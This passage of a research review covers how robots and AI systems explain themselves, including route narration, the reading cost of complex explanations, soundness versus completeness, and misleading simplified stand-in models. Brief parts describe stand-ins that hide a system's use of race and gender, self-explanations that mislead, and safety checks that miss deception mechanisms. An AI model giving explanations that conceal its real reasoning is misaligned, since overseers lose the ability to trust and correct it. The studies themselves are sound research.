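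- Abstraction sets the vocabulary. The four levels are map coordinates; angles, distances and times; left and right turns and straight stretches; and landmarks such as corridors, kitchens and numbered offices.
- Specificity sets how finely the program divides the journey. A general picture treats it as one piece, a summary has a piece for each floor of each building, and a detailed narrative covers every stretch of the route.
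- Locality sets which part of the journey to describe: all of it, one region such as a floor, or the area around a single landmark.

Rosenthal and colleagues use "abstraction" more narrowly than most researchers. Their abstraction setting is a form of translation, while their specificity setting is closer to aggregation. Their locality setting concerns relevance, because it selects part of the journey without making the description coarser.

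The program first chooses a vocabulary, then labels the points on the route with any landmarks it needs. It cuts the route down to the part the user cares about and divides that part into segments. Finally, it describes each segment by filling in a sentence template that the researchers wrote by hand, and joins the sentences together.

In one example, a robot travelled from office 3201 on the third floor to office 7416 on the seventh. When the program was set to describe the whole route in full detail using landmarks, its narration had seven parts: starting from office 3201, going through the 3200 corridor, taking the lift to the seventh floor, crossing a bridge, passing the kitchen, going through the 7400 corridor and reaching office 7416. When it was set to give only an overview of the seventh floor, using distances and times, it produced one sentence: "I traveled 56.18 meters and took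 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

Someone looking for a parcel the robot had dropped would want the long version, which shows where the robot had been. The short version is better for someone checking the robot's speed, which works out at about 0.75 metres per second. Neither would help an office worker who wanted to know why the robot was late, one of the needs Rosenthal and colleagues mention, because the narrations describe the route and give no reasons at any level of detail.

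Everyday words do not always make a description shorter. The researchers generated narrations at all 36 combinations of settings for 24 routes. Detailed narratives averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, compared with 14 to 21 for summaries and 10 to 18 for general pictures. Among summaries and general pictures, those with landmarks were longer than those with distances or turns. Summaries were only slightly longer than general pictures, largely because half the routes stayed on one floor, where the two are identical.

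These counts show that the settings change the text as intended. The study did not test the narrations on readers, so it does not show which combination people understood best or preferred. It also covers only routes, where most of the places that matter in a building already have familiar names, whereas many internal variables have none. If a designer describes every battery below 20% as "low", a robot at 19% gets the same label as one at 4%, and a robot at 20% gets a different one. Words can also imply more than a sensor has measured, which can make the simplified account false.

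Later systems use language models instead of fixed templates. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* presents RONAR, which turns several kinds of robot data into a narration. RONAR outperformed earlier methods and made recovery from failures more efficient. These results are better evidence of usefulness than a word count.

### What detail costs the reader

Two studies from a group at Harvard and Google measured how much longer people take when an explanation becomes more complex. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) showed 600 people facts about an alien, a recommendation of food or medicine for it, and the rules a system had supposedly used to make the recommendation. Participants had to check whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could rely on what they already knew.

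For example, one line might define "windy" as "coughing or checking the news", and another might recommend fruit and grains if it is windy and the weekend. A participant told that the alien is coughing at the weekend has to combine both lines. "Windy" is a new concept, a label that the explanation defines and then uses. The researchers could instead write "coughing or checking the news" wherever the label would have appeared.

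Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeated the work with 900 recruits and two more tasks. In one, people had to work out a suitable recommendation themselves. In the other, they had to decide whether a change in the facts would alter the verdict on a recommendation. The researchers excluded people who failed the practice questions or took extremely long over an answer, which left 452 and 367 participants in the studies.

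The table shows the estimated change in response time, in seconds, for correct answers.

| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues, food | Narayanan and colleagues, medicine | Lage and colleagues, food | Lage and colleagues, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more item in the recommendation part of a rule | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
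| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

New concepts slowed participants considerably in both studies, and going from one concept to five added more than 20 seconds in the second. The effect of length was less consistent. Going from two lines to ten added nearly half a minute in the first study but only eight or nine seconds in the second, where the effect was statistically significant in just one of the two settings. Repetition added little time, and its effect was not significant in the second study. Lage and colleagues point out that developers have put effort into avoiding repetition in rules, and suggest concentrating on length and new concepts instead.

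People were much faster when the explanation spelled the concepts out than when it used labels, although Narayanan and colleagues had expected labels to save time. The extra line needed to define each label may explain part of the difference, but the effect seems too large for that alone. They also suggest that people may have been frustrated at having to find several relevant lines instead of one.

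This result is a reason for caution about moving up a hierarchy, because a drive such as "Detect human" is also a label for a group of conditions and actions. But the experiments put labels at a disadvantage. Each question was about a different alien, and the explanation used each label only once or twice, so people had to learn the label but had little chance to benefit from it. The studies did not compare frequent users with one-time users, but an operator who sees "Detect human" hundreds of times a week may well save time with the label, while a visitor who sees it once would probably prefer "looking for a person".

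More complex explanations mostly made people slower without making them less accurate. In the first study's medical setting, accuracy fell with length and rose with the number of new concepts, but neither effect appeared in the second study. Accuracy probably held up because participants were told to put accuracy first and speed second. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that people made many more mistakes when they had to answer quickly or within a time limit. A complicated explanation may therefore lead an operator in a hurry to make more errors instead of taking longer.

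People usually took 14 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a change would alter the verdict than to work out a recommendation, and they got it wrong more often. A designer who expects users to ask what-if questions may help them more by calculating the answers than by trimming the rules.

### Estimating the effort of reading a chart

Counting lines and concepts works for rules, but many explanations are charts. In *COGAM*, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate the mental effort of reading charts that explain house-price predictions. A sparse linear model gives each feature a single weight, which can be shown as a bar. A generalised additive model also adds up separate contributions from the features, but each contribution can follow a curve and so needs its own line chart. The curves are usually more accurate but take more effort to read.

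The researchers divided each curve into "visual chunks", the sections between its peaks and troughs. A curve that changes direction three times has four chunks. They then measured how long 305 people took to study and memorise displays with different mixtures of curves, straight lines and bars, and arrived at these weights:

effort = chunks in curves + 1.83 × straight-line charts + 0.686 × bars

A display with one four-chunk curve, two straight-line charts and five bars would score 4 + 3.66 + 3.43, or about 11.1. Replacing the two straight-line charts with bars would reduce the score to 8.8. The COGAM software searches for models with high accuracy and a low score by smoothing curves, turning some into bars and leaving out weak features.

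The reading times support counting chunks less strongly than the formula suggests. Displays with more curved charts took longer to read, but for a given number of curved charts, displays with more chunks took slightly less time. The positive weight for chunks comes from combining these two results, using the study's average of about 3.4 chunks per curve. The data therefore support limiting the number of charts more clearly than they support smoothing the curves. Even with age and recall accuracy included, the statistical model explained only about a third of the variation in reading time.

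The main experiment, with 398 people, compared bars alone, curves alone and a COGAM mixture. Participants read the mixture faster than the curves and remembered it better, and it did as well as the bars on both measures. But when they could see the display and had to calculate how a change in one feature would affect the price, they were most accurate with curves, less accurate with the mixture and least accurate with bars. This last result matters because people can usually look at an agent's display again instead of relying on memory.

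Participants' ratings of their effort did not differ between the displays, so asking users whether a display is demanding may miss a real difference in reading time. The participants were also unusually good with charts, as only about a fifth of those who attempted the main experiment passed a screening test. Abdul and colleagues conclude that most lay users would need something simpler, such as plain text.

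Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, provide better evidence that the shape of a curve matters. They asked 57 people, all of whom had passed a test on reading line graphs, to rate the effort of reading individual curves on a scale from 1 to 9. Across 144 curves, the number of kinks, meaning peaks and troughs, explained 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings. The number of visual chunks explained 85.7%, so the two measures performed almost equally well. The formula for kinks is:

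predicted effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

Because of the logarithm, each additional kink adds less to the score than the one before. A curve with four kinks scores 3.9, one with six scores 4.4 and one with 50 scores 7.1. A developer can use the score to compare curves without running a new study each time.

The ratings concern single curves without labels or context, so they do not show how people cope with a screen full of charts. Kruschel and colleagues measured only the effort of reading a curve, not the value of the information in it. Smoothing away a kink would reduce the predicted effort by the same amount whether the kink was noise in the data or marked the temperature at which a machine starts to fail.

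## When a simplified explanation becomes false or incomplete

A simplified explanation can say something untrue about the agent or leave out something the user needs. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) distinguish these failings with two terms from formal logic. Soundness is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the agent, and completeness is how much of the agent's workings the explanation covers.

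R5's Sleep drive shows the difference. A designer could explain it in four ways:

| | High completeness | Low completeness |
|---|---|---|
| High soundness | R5 sleeps for a fixed interval to save its battery. The longer it has been awake, the higher a priority sleep becomes, but it sleeps only near an obstacle and never while confirming that it has found a person. | R5 sleeps only near an obstacle. |
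| Low soundness | R5 sleeps when its battery is low, it is near an obstacle and nobody is around. | R5 sleeps when its battery is low. |

Dropping a condition lowers completeness. Someone who knows only about the obstacles has a true explanation, but may wonder why R5 drives past a dozen walls without stopping. Substituting a simpler rule lowers soundness. The explanation at the bottom left covers all three conditions, but two of them are wrong. R5 doesn't wait for its battery to run down, and it can sleep with people nearby. A worker who believes this explanation may carry a well-charged robot back to its charger.

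A short or coarse explanation can still be sound. For example, "R5 is asleep and will wake by itself" is true, although it leaves out nearly everything about the drive.

### A music recommender explained in four ways

Kulesza and colleagues tested both properties on a working music recommender. Each participant named five artists. The system compared these with the listening habits of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm, found the 15 most similar listeners and picked 20 artists they often played. It then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists. Each tree was a series of tests, such as whether a song's tempo fell within a certain range, learned from a different random selection of songs. The system recommended the songs that got the most votes from the trees.

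The 17 participants, none of whom had a background in computer science, listened to up to eight songs and received explanations on paper. Four people saw each version, except the medium one, which five saw.

| Explanation | Reason for the song | Similar listeners shown | Confidence score | Overview of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full: high soundness, high completeness | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes | Yes |
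| Medium on both | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Accurate but partial: high soundness, low completeness | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No | No |
| Simplified but broad: low soundness, high completeness | A single test on one feature | 15 | Yes | Yes |

Everyone also received a list of the song features the system could use. The simplified sheets contradicted the way the system worked. One gave danceability as the reason for a song and marked tempo, energy and loudness as not used, although the 100 trees could use all of these.

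After each song, a researcher asked the participant why they thought the system had chosen it. Kulesza and colleagues scored people's mental models by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. People with the full explanation had three of the four highest scores and gave the only correct descriptions, in the final questionnaire, of how the system chose songs. Most of those with the medium explanation scored near the bottom. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the full explanation to overwhelm people and the medium one to be the best compromise.

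The accurate but partial explanation also produced some of the worst mental models. The two groups that saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail an average of 7.0 times per person, compared with 3.3 in the other two groups. The extra material in the full explanation seems to have made up for this confusion.

People given the simplified but broad explanation were the most positive about its benefits relative to the effort, more than three times as positive as the medium and accurate-but-partial groups. They also gave the three lowest trust ratings, and one of them couldn't understand why the sheets kept coming back to loudness. They rightly doubted the explanation's accuracy, but they also rated it as incomplete, although it covered as much as the full one. Participants overall rated soundness and completeness nearly the same, so designers can't rely on users to report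 which is missing.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) also found that untruthful explanations could reduce trust. The effect depended on the system's accuracy and occurred with systems of medium accuracy.

### Which to give up first

Kulesza and colleagues recommend explanations that are high in both soundness and completeness. They advise designers to give up soundness and keep completeness if users find these explanations too much work.

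This is a lot to conclude from groups of four or five people, without statistical tests. One unusually attentive participant could have changed how the groups ranked. The design also makes it hard to tell what helped, because only the two high-completeness groups received the overview of the process. Their better understanding may have come from that flow chart. Half of the participants who referred to it described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. The confidence score also counted towards completeness, but only two people mentioned it. The study therefore gives stronger support for showing people an overview of how the agent works than for completeness in general.

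A false explanation also had mild consequences, since the worst outcome was a playlist the listener disliked. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, describe experiments in which incorrect explanations did more damage. In one, the incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds with an AI's help. In another, on architectural styles, people who had seen incorrect explanations also did worse when they later worked alone.

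Giving up soundness may not make an explanation easy to follow. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) argues that switching to a simpler kind of model is neither necessary nor sufficient for users to understand it, because a simple formula can still depend on convoluted features. In high-stakes work, it is safer to simplify by cutting detail while keeping every statement true, and to tell the user what the explanation leaves out.

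### Does understanding help people correct an agent?

Kulesza and colleagues cared about mental models because they wanted users to be able to correct a recommender's mistakes. A year earlier, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) had studied how mental models relate to such corrections in *Tell Me More?*, where they gave 62 people an internet radio service called AuPair for five days. Listeners could steer it by rating songs, asking for more energetic music, or telling it to prefer or avoid music with certain descriptions.

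Everyone received a 15-minute introduction to the controls. Thirty people, chosen at random, also had a 15-minute lesson on how the system worked, including how it judged two artists to be similar. They scored higher on a comprehension test immediately afterwards and again five days later. The other 32 people's scores did not change significantly after they used the radio, although their average confidence in their understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7.

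The evidence that this understanding helped people correct the radio is weaker. The two groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the playlists, and people's final comprehension scores did not predict satisfaction either. People whose scores rose the most over the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the radio had been worth the effort, but improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers. The link between improvement and satisfaction narrowly missed statistical significance.

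Better understanding may have helped people steer the radio, or people who steered it successfully may have learned from the results. Kulesza and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because making more adjustments was associated with improved understanding only among people who had taken the lesson. With about 30 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. The study also had no independent measure of success, since only the listener can judge whether a playlist suits her. A few people complained that AuPair lacked the music they wanted, a problem that better understanding could not have fixed.

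### Experts and an underwater vehicle

Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, applied the same two terms to autonomous underwater vehicles. Their 21 participants, who all worked with software for such vehicles, watched videos of three missions, each with a text chat in which an operator asked a question, such as why a vehicle was spiralling upwards. To prepare the answers, the researchers had built a tree of possible reasons from an expert's commentary on recorded missions.

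A brief answer might give a GPS fix as the reason, meaning the vehicle was finding its position by satellite. A detailed answer added that it was doing this at the start of a survey to improve data quality. Seven people saw each version and rated their understanding and the value of reading the answers from 1 to 7.

| Answers | Helped me understand how the vehicles work | Helped me understand what they were doing | Worth reading | Trust |
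|---|---|---|---|---|
| All likely reasons, in detail | 5.05 | 5.57 | 5.76 | 77% |
| Only the likeliest reason, in detail | 4.81 | 5.19 | 5.62 | 68% |
| All likely reasons, briefly | 5.57 | 6.14 | 6.24 | 72% |

Only the differences in understanding were statistically significant, with brief answers rated higher than both detailed versions. The tests appear to have treated each person's ratings of the three videos as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The ratings also measure how much people felt they had learned, whereas Kulesza and colleagues scored what their participants could explain.

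Both studies found that leaving out reasons is a bad way to simplify. In one mission, the most likely reason changed as more data came in. People who had been shown both possible reasons from the start could make sense of the change, but those who had been shown only one saw the system replace its answer with another. The studies' results differ on how much detail to give. The music listeners did best with the full explanation, and the vehicle experts did best with the brief one. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that the experts already knew much of what was in the detailed answers.

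The vehicle study classifies the brief answers as low in soundness, but "the vehicle is doing a GPS fix" is true. By the music study's definition, it is sound but less detailed. The result therefore supports giving experts brief answers, but not false ones.

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) also suggests that people value complete explanations and don't necessarily mind complex ones. It examined explanations of what would have to change for a different outcome. People's ratings of an explanation's completeness helped predict their satisfaction with it, while its complexity was largely unrelated to their satisfaction.

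### True statements that lead to false beliefs

A sound explanation can still leave people believing something false, because they fill the gaps themselves. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) call such explanations leaky. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Each person saw three accurate explanations of one applicant's score: how much each detail had contributed, the smallest set of changes that would produce a better score, and curves showing how the score would change if one detail changed.

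People usually read correctly what an explanation showed, but when a question went beyond it, they rarely said that the answer was missing. All nine tried to work out from the curves which details had mattered most, and one chose on-time payments because that curve was the steepest. But a steep curve shows only that the score would move a lot if the detail changed. An applicant with an average payment record might have gained or lost very little from it. Seven people also assumed that the details in the smallest set of changes had mattered most in the original decision.

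*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) had proposed pairing an explanation with a second one that fills its gaps. In the interviews, showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct people's mistakes. Some took a second explanation as confirming their misreading of the first, and others ignored whatever didn't fit. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first tells the user why the current explanation can't answer the question, then supplies one that can. In a study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise conclusions that an explanation did not support.

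An explanation can also leave out the case against the agent's answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge a language model's answers to science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve. Half the answers were wrong. Without an explanation, people accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. When shown an argument for the answer, they accepted 74% and 58%. When shown arguments for and against it, they accepted 68% and 47%. The two-sided version reduced the more dangerous error, accepting a wrong answer, although overall accuracy was only about two percentage points higher than with the one-sided version, and each version had just 25 participants.

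### What 95% agreement can hide

Designers often explain a complicated model with a simpler stand-in, as Kulesza and colleagues did when they trained one tree to imitate 100. The usual measure of a stand-in's quality is fidelity, the share of cases in which its output matches the original's. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, define it more generally:

fidelity = 1 − average mismatch between the outputs of the stand-in and the original

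If a mismatch counts as 1 and a match as 0, this is the number of matching cases divided by the total.

Suppose an agent runs a cold store, and its records contain 1,000 occasions when the air became too warm. Each time, the agent called an engineer if the door was closed. If the door was open, it waited, because in its training data an open door nearly always meant that staff were unloading a lorry. The simplified explanation is that the agent calls an engineer whenever the store is too warm.

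| Situation | Occasions | Agent | Stand-in | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too warm, door closed | 950 | Calls an engineer | Calls an engineer | 100% |
| Too warm, door open | 50 | Waits | Calls an engineer | 0% |
| All occasions | 1,000 | | | 95% |

The rule is short and correct 95% of the time, but all its errors occur when the agent lets the store warm up. If the door jams open overnight, a manager who has read the rule will expect a call and not get one. Reporting fidelity separately for open and closed doors would reveal the problem, but only if someone thinks to check the door.

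Fidelity also depends on the mix of cases. If the door jammed so often that it was open on half of the warm occasions, fidelity would fall to 50% even though neither the agent nor the rule had changed. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found a similar weakness in simplified neural networks, which matched the originals less well on new kinds of data than on familiar ones. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends testing an explanation on data altered so that the real mechanism should still work but accidental shortcuts should not.

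Averages can also hide failures in explanations that language models write about themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that these explanations generally help predict what a model will do, but that about 7% of those from frontier models misled every predictor.

Agents add a further difficulty because each action affects the situations they meet next. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) used a decision tree to stand in for a neural network that balanced a pole on a moving cart. On recorded situations, the tree approximated the network's smooth range of forces with a few fixed levels. When the tree controlled the cart, it switched rapidly between pushing in opposite directions, while the network made gentle adjustments. A designer who wants to know whether a stand-in behaves like the agent should therefore test it in control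 of the task as well as on recorded situations.

### The same answers for different reasons

Even perfect fidelity does not guarantee soundness, because fidelity measures only whether outputs match, not whether they were produced for the same reasons. If two weather feeds always agree, a stand-in that reads one will match an agent that reads the other in every case. This is harmless with weather feeds, but Lakkaraju and Bastani showed how the same effect could hide discrimination.

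Lakkaraju and Bastani surveyed 47 law students about which facts a system should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted the system to use the defendant's previous time in jail and record of missing court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a system that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. They also built three stand-ins for it, each with a fidelity of at least 97%. Forty-one of the students saw either the system's real rules or one of the stand-ins, and said whether they would trust the system enough to deploy it.

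| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the system |
|---|---|---|
| The system's real rules | 100% | 9% |
| Stand-in with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Stand-in with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Stand-in with only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

The most misleading stand-in could leave out race and gender because other facts about a defendant are correlated with them. A warning that the explanations showed only correlations did not prevent the effect. Each version had only about ten students, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to be due to chance. In a small follow-up, six other students could explore different explanations of the system, including ones organised by race or gender, and only one trusted the system.

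A simplified stand-in can miss what matters even when nobody intends to deceive. *Faithful to What?* (2025) found linear stand-ins that closely matched a neural network's outputs but predicted real outcomes worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. They captured most of the network's behaviour but not the part that made it accurate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises the same concern about safety checks. If researchers find no mechanism for deception in a simplified copy of a neural network, the original may still contain one, since the two can reach the same output by different computations.

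### How wrong an explanation can be

Baer and colleagues tested how much inaccuracy people can tolerate in the reason an explanation gives. They showed 200 people jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the curve contained an added peak or valley, and a coloured highlight showed where to look. For some participants, the researchers shifted the highlight so that it only partly covered that stretch. After 20 practice curves with feedback, people predicted the AI's decision on 20 more.

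| Share of the highlight in the right place | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | People who could describe the real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

At 70%, the explanation was nearly useless, although most of the highlight was still in the right place. The result for 85% was inconclusive because the true effect could be a loss of about 15 percentage points or no loss at all. These thresholds come from one artificial task in which people had no other knowledge to rely on, so a designer can't adopt them as a standard for a robot or a recommender.

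Even with the fully correct highlight, many people had to guess, because it showed them where to look but not what to look for. People's ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the highlight was fully correct. A satisfaction survey would therefore have been a poor way to find out that the other highlights were misleading people.

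## Diagrams, speech, text and confidence displays

A sentence could have told the people in Baer and colleagues' experiment what to look for, which the coloured highlights could not. Each form of presentation suits some information better than others:

- A diagram keeps many items in view at once, so users can scan it, compare items and look back at it.
- Speech reaches people whose eyes are busy. It arrives in sequence, though, and a listener who misses a phrase can't go back to it.
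- Text can give reasons. "I backed away because there was a wall on my left" fits on one line but would be awkward to draw.
- Augmented reality lays computer graphics over a camera's view of the real world. It can attach information to the machine it concerns, which is useful in a room with several robots.

When information arrives in sequence, its order matters. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) describes a study of people who meet a robot in a warehouse corridor. Participants received the robot's plan one step at a time and guessed its goal. When the most informative steps came first, 85% of their guesses were right after a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. To do as well, they needed half the plan when the steps ran from last to first, and almost all of it when the steps ran in their natural order. The participants read the steps, but listeners have even more reason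 to want the important part first.

### R5 with and without its diagram

Wortham and colleagues tested the live diagram of R5's plan on people with no training in using the robot. For the first experiment, they filmed R5 for about five minutes as it moved around a pen and interacted with a researcher. They divided 45 people into two groups with similar numbers of programmers and about the same mix of men and women. One group watched only the film, while the other also saw the diagram, in which R5's drives lit up as they became active. The researchers hid the lower levels of the plan and did not explain the diagram.

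Participants then described in their own words what the robot was doing, why it stopped, why its lights flashed and what the person in the film was doing. One researcher, who didn't know which group an answer came from, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points. The question about stopping proved ambiguous, because R5 pauses to look around as well as to sleep. Dropping it left a maximum score of 6.

In the second experiment, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched R5 in its pen for at least three minutes. A large monitor at the front of the pen showed the diagram during some periods and was off during others.

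| | Film only | Film and diagram | In person, no diagram | In person, with diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Understanding, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood R5's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said R5 was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of R5's intelligence, from 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The diagram nearly doubled understanding scores in both settings, and a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The in-person scores may not be on quite the same scale as the online ones, because the researchers reworded the question about stopping and counted it in the in-person study. That should have raised the maximum score to 8, but they still report scores out of 6. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two groups at the science centre.

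People who saw the diagram still earned fewer than 60% of the points on average, and many misread the robot's purpose. One participant with a technical degree thought it might be looking for certain colours. Only one of the people who saw the diagram online realised that R5's longer pauses were sleep, even though the Sleep drive lit up each time. The ambiguous question partly explains this, but the result also shows that people can overlook something displayed in plain view.

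The online result about thinking surprised Wortham and colleagues, who had expected that seeing the robot's workings would make people less inclined to describe it as if it had a mind. They suggest that viewers had assumed it was easy for a robot to find its way around, and were struck by how many steps it took. The online difference was only just statistically significant, and the smaller difference at the science centre was not significant.

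The experiments tested only one diagram and do not show what people gained from watching it live. The drive names were readable, so anyone who saw "Detect Human" on the screen had a strong hint about the robot's purpose. A printed list of the six drives might have produced some of the same improvement. Testing that would require a third group that saw the list but no live display.

### R5's plan spoken aloud

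Speech appears to have improved understanding of R5 about as much as the diagram did, but this finding comes from comparing the results of separate experiments, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. Wortham and Rogers also found that speech had no significant effect on people's emotional response to the robot, although it may have made the response slightly more positive.

Wortham reports in his 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, that speech also made people who watched a robot on video much more confident that they understood its behaviour. He suggests that talking robots may deceive people more easily than silent ones. Average accuracy did not exceed 59% in any of the thesis's experiments, with either form of display.

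A robot's appearance can also draw attention away from its display. In some of his experiments, Wortham gave the robot a simple bee-like cover. People understood the robot better with the cover on, perhaps because they watched it more closely. But they paid less attention to the displays, and the displays improved their understanding less than they did without the cover.

### The diagram on a phone

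The original diagram needs a computer and a screen near the robot, so Wortham and colleagues helped develop a phone version that uses augmented reality. The user points the phone's camera at R5 and draws a rectangle around it. The app then displays the plan beside the robot and follows the robot as it moves. Because a phone screen is small, the app starts with only the high-level elements, listing the drives in order of priority. Tapping a drive opens the part of the plan beneath it and hides the other drives.

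Forty-five people watched R5 for at least three minutes, 22 of them with the app. On scales from 1 to 5, those with the app rated the robot as more alive (3.27, against 2.39 without the app), more lively (4.14 against 3.30) and friendlier (3.77 against 3.17). The researchers suggest that it seemed livelier because the app showed it making decisions even when it was standing still. However, they compared at least 11 such ratings, enough that one or two differences could easily arise by chance. The app made no difference to whether people thought the robot was thinking.

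Twenty people in each group answered the question. Of these, 17 with the app would trust a robot like this in their home, compared with 11 without it. Wortham and colleagues suggest that the app reassured people about their privacy by showing them that R5 has no recording equipment. But one app user they quote thought the robot was "occasionally taking pictures". If others believed this too, the extra trust must have come from something else, such as finding the robot friendlier.

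The researchers also conclude that the app improved understanding. They asked people what the robot was doing, but printed a selection of the answers instead of scoring them all. Some of the app users' answers are clearly better, such as one about exploring and trying to detect humans, but a selection can't show how common such answers were. The study didn't compare the phone with a monitor, so it didn't test whether placing the plan next to the robot helps.

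### Progress reports from a second robot

Augmented reality of this kind doesn't help when the robot is out of sight. Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026), in *Bridging the Awareness Gap*, studied a wheeled robot with an arm, which fetched water, crisps or fruit from another room while the user stayed with Pepper, a humanoid robot with a built-in tablet. Each of the 30 participants tried two versions. In one, they learned nothing about the wheeled robot's progress unless the task finally failed. In the other, Pepper announced each stage, such as searching or grasping, and showed progress on its tablet. It also told the user if the wheeled robot ran into trouble, and asked whether that robot should try again.

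Participants' average rating of how well they understood the system rose from 3.12 to 4.31 out of 5, and 83% preferred the version with announcements. Zhao and colleagues did not test what people had understood, but they used video to measure how much of the time people faced something relevant to the task. This rose from 16% to 85%.

Zhao and colleagues treat the rise in attention as a benefit, but it could equally be a drawback for someone waiting for a bottle of water. Part of the appeal of a robot that works in another room is that its owner can do something else, and speech helps with this because people can listen without looking at a screen. A version with speech alone would show whether people kept watching because of the tablet.

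The announcements did not significantly lengthen the task, which took 187 seconds with them and 196 without. Starting the task took 16 seconds longer with announcements, because Pepper had to confirm the request. The fetching robot then happened to need fewer attempts to grasp objects, and Zhao and colleagues think this may have made up the lost time.

Pepper combined speech, a progress display, requests for permission and a physical presence. Zhao and colleagues credit part of the effect to the robot's physical presence, which they think engages people more than a phone or tablet would. They did not test a phone or tablet, so a simple progress bar on one of those devices might have worked nearly as well.

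### The same guess, seen or heard

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, compared visual and spoken forms directly. Their participants used a game controller to steer a robot arm, while the robot tried to guess which object they wanted and helped them reach it. The arm followed a mixture of the two commands:

movement = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

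The value of α lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the robot's confidence in its guess. At 0.6, the robot's command has more weight than the user's, so a wrong guess pulls the arm towards the wrong object. Without a display, the user has to infer the robot's guess from the movement.

The researchers tested four ways to reveal the guess:

- a box around the likeliest object on a screen
- boxes around all the objects, with percentages and a colour scale from red (unlikely) to green (likely)
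- a spoken name, such as "bottle", whenever the guess changed
- spoken percentages for the likeliest objects.

Twenty-five people tried each of these, along with the same assistance without a display and an arm they controlled entirely themselves. In one task, they put bottles and condiments on shelves. In the other, they picked three items from a cluttered group of six and sorted them for recycling.

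With all four displays, the robot's guess was right for a larger share of the time and changed fewer times. The guessing software was identical throughout, so the improvement must have come from how people steered once they knew the robot's guess. The four displays did not differ significantly on these measures, so a single box or a spoken word was evidently enough to produce the improvement.

People's opinions of the displays varied much more. They rated visual displays more helpful than speech for understanding the robot's plan, and they trusted the robot more when they had visual displays. The table shows which version they liked best.

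| Version | Shelving | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| User controls the arm alone | 4% | 8% |
| Assistance without a display | 8% | 4% |
| One box | 24% | 48% |
| All boxes, with percentages and colours | 52% | 16% |
| Spoken name | 12% | 16% |
| Spoken percentages | 0% | 8% |

Most people enjoyed seeing the percentages when there was little else to look at. In the cluttered task, one participant stopped looking at the labels and numbers. Spoken percentages were unpopular in both tasks because people had to listen to them while steering, and again whenever the robot's guess changed. One person found them "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". Some people did prefer the short spoken name, because they could keep their eyes on the arm.

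The detailed spoken version left out any object with a confidence below 40%, so it differed from the detailed on-screen version in content as well as form. The participants came from a university campus and had an average age of 28. Belsare and colleagues have yet to test the displays on people with motor impairments, one of the groups such arms are meant to help. People who find it hard to turn their heads towards a screen might well prefer speech.

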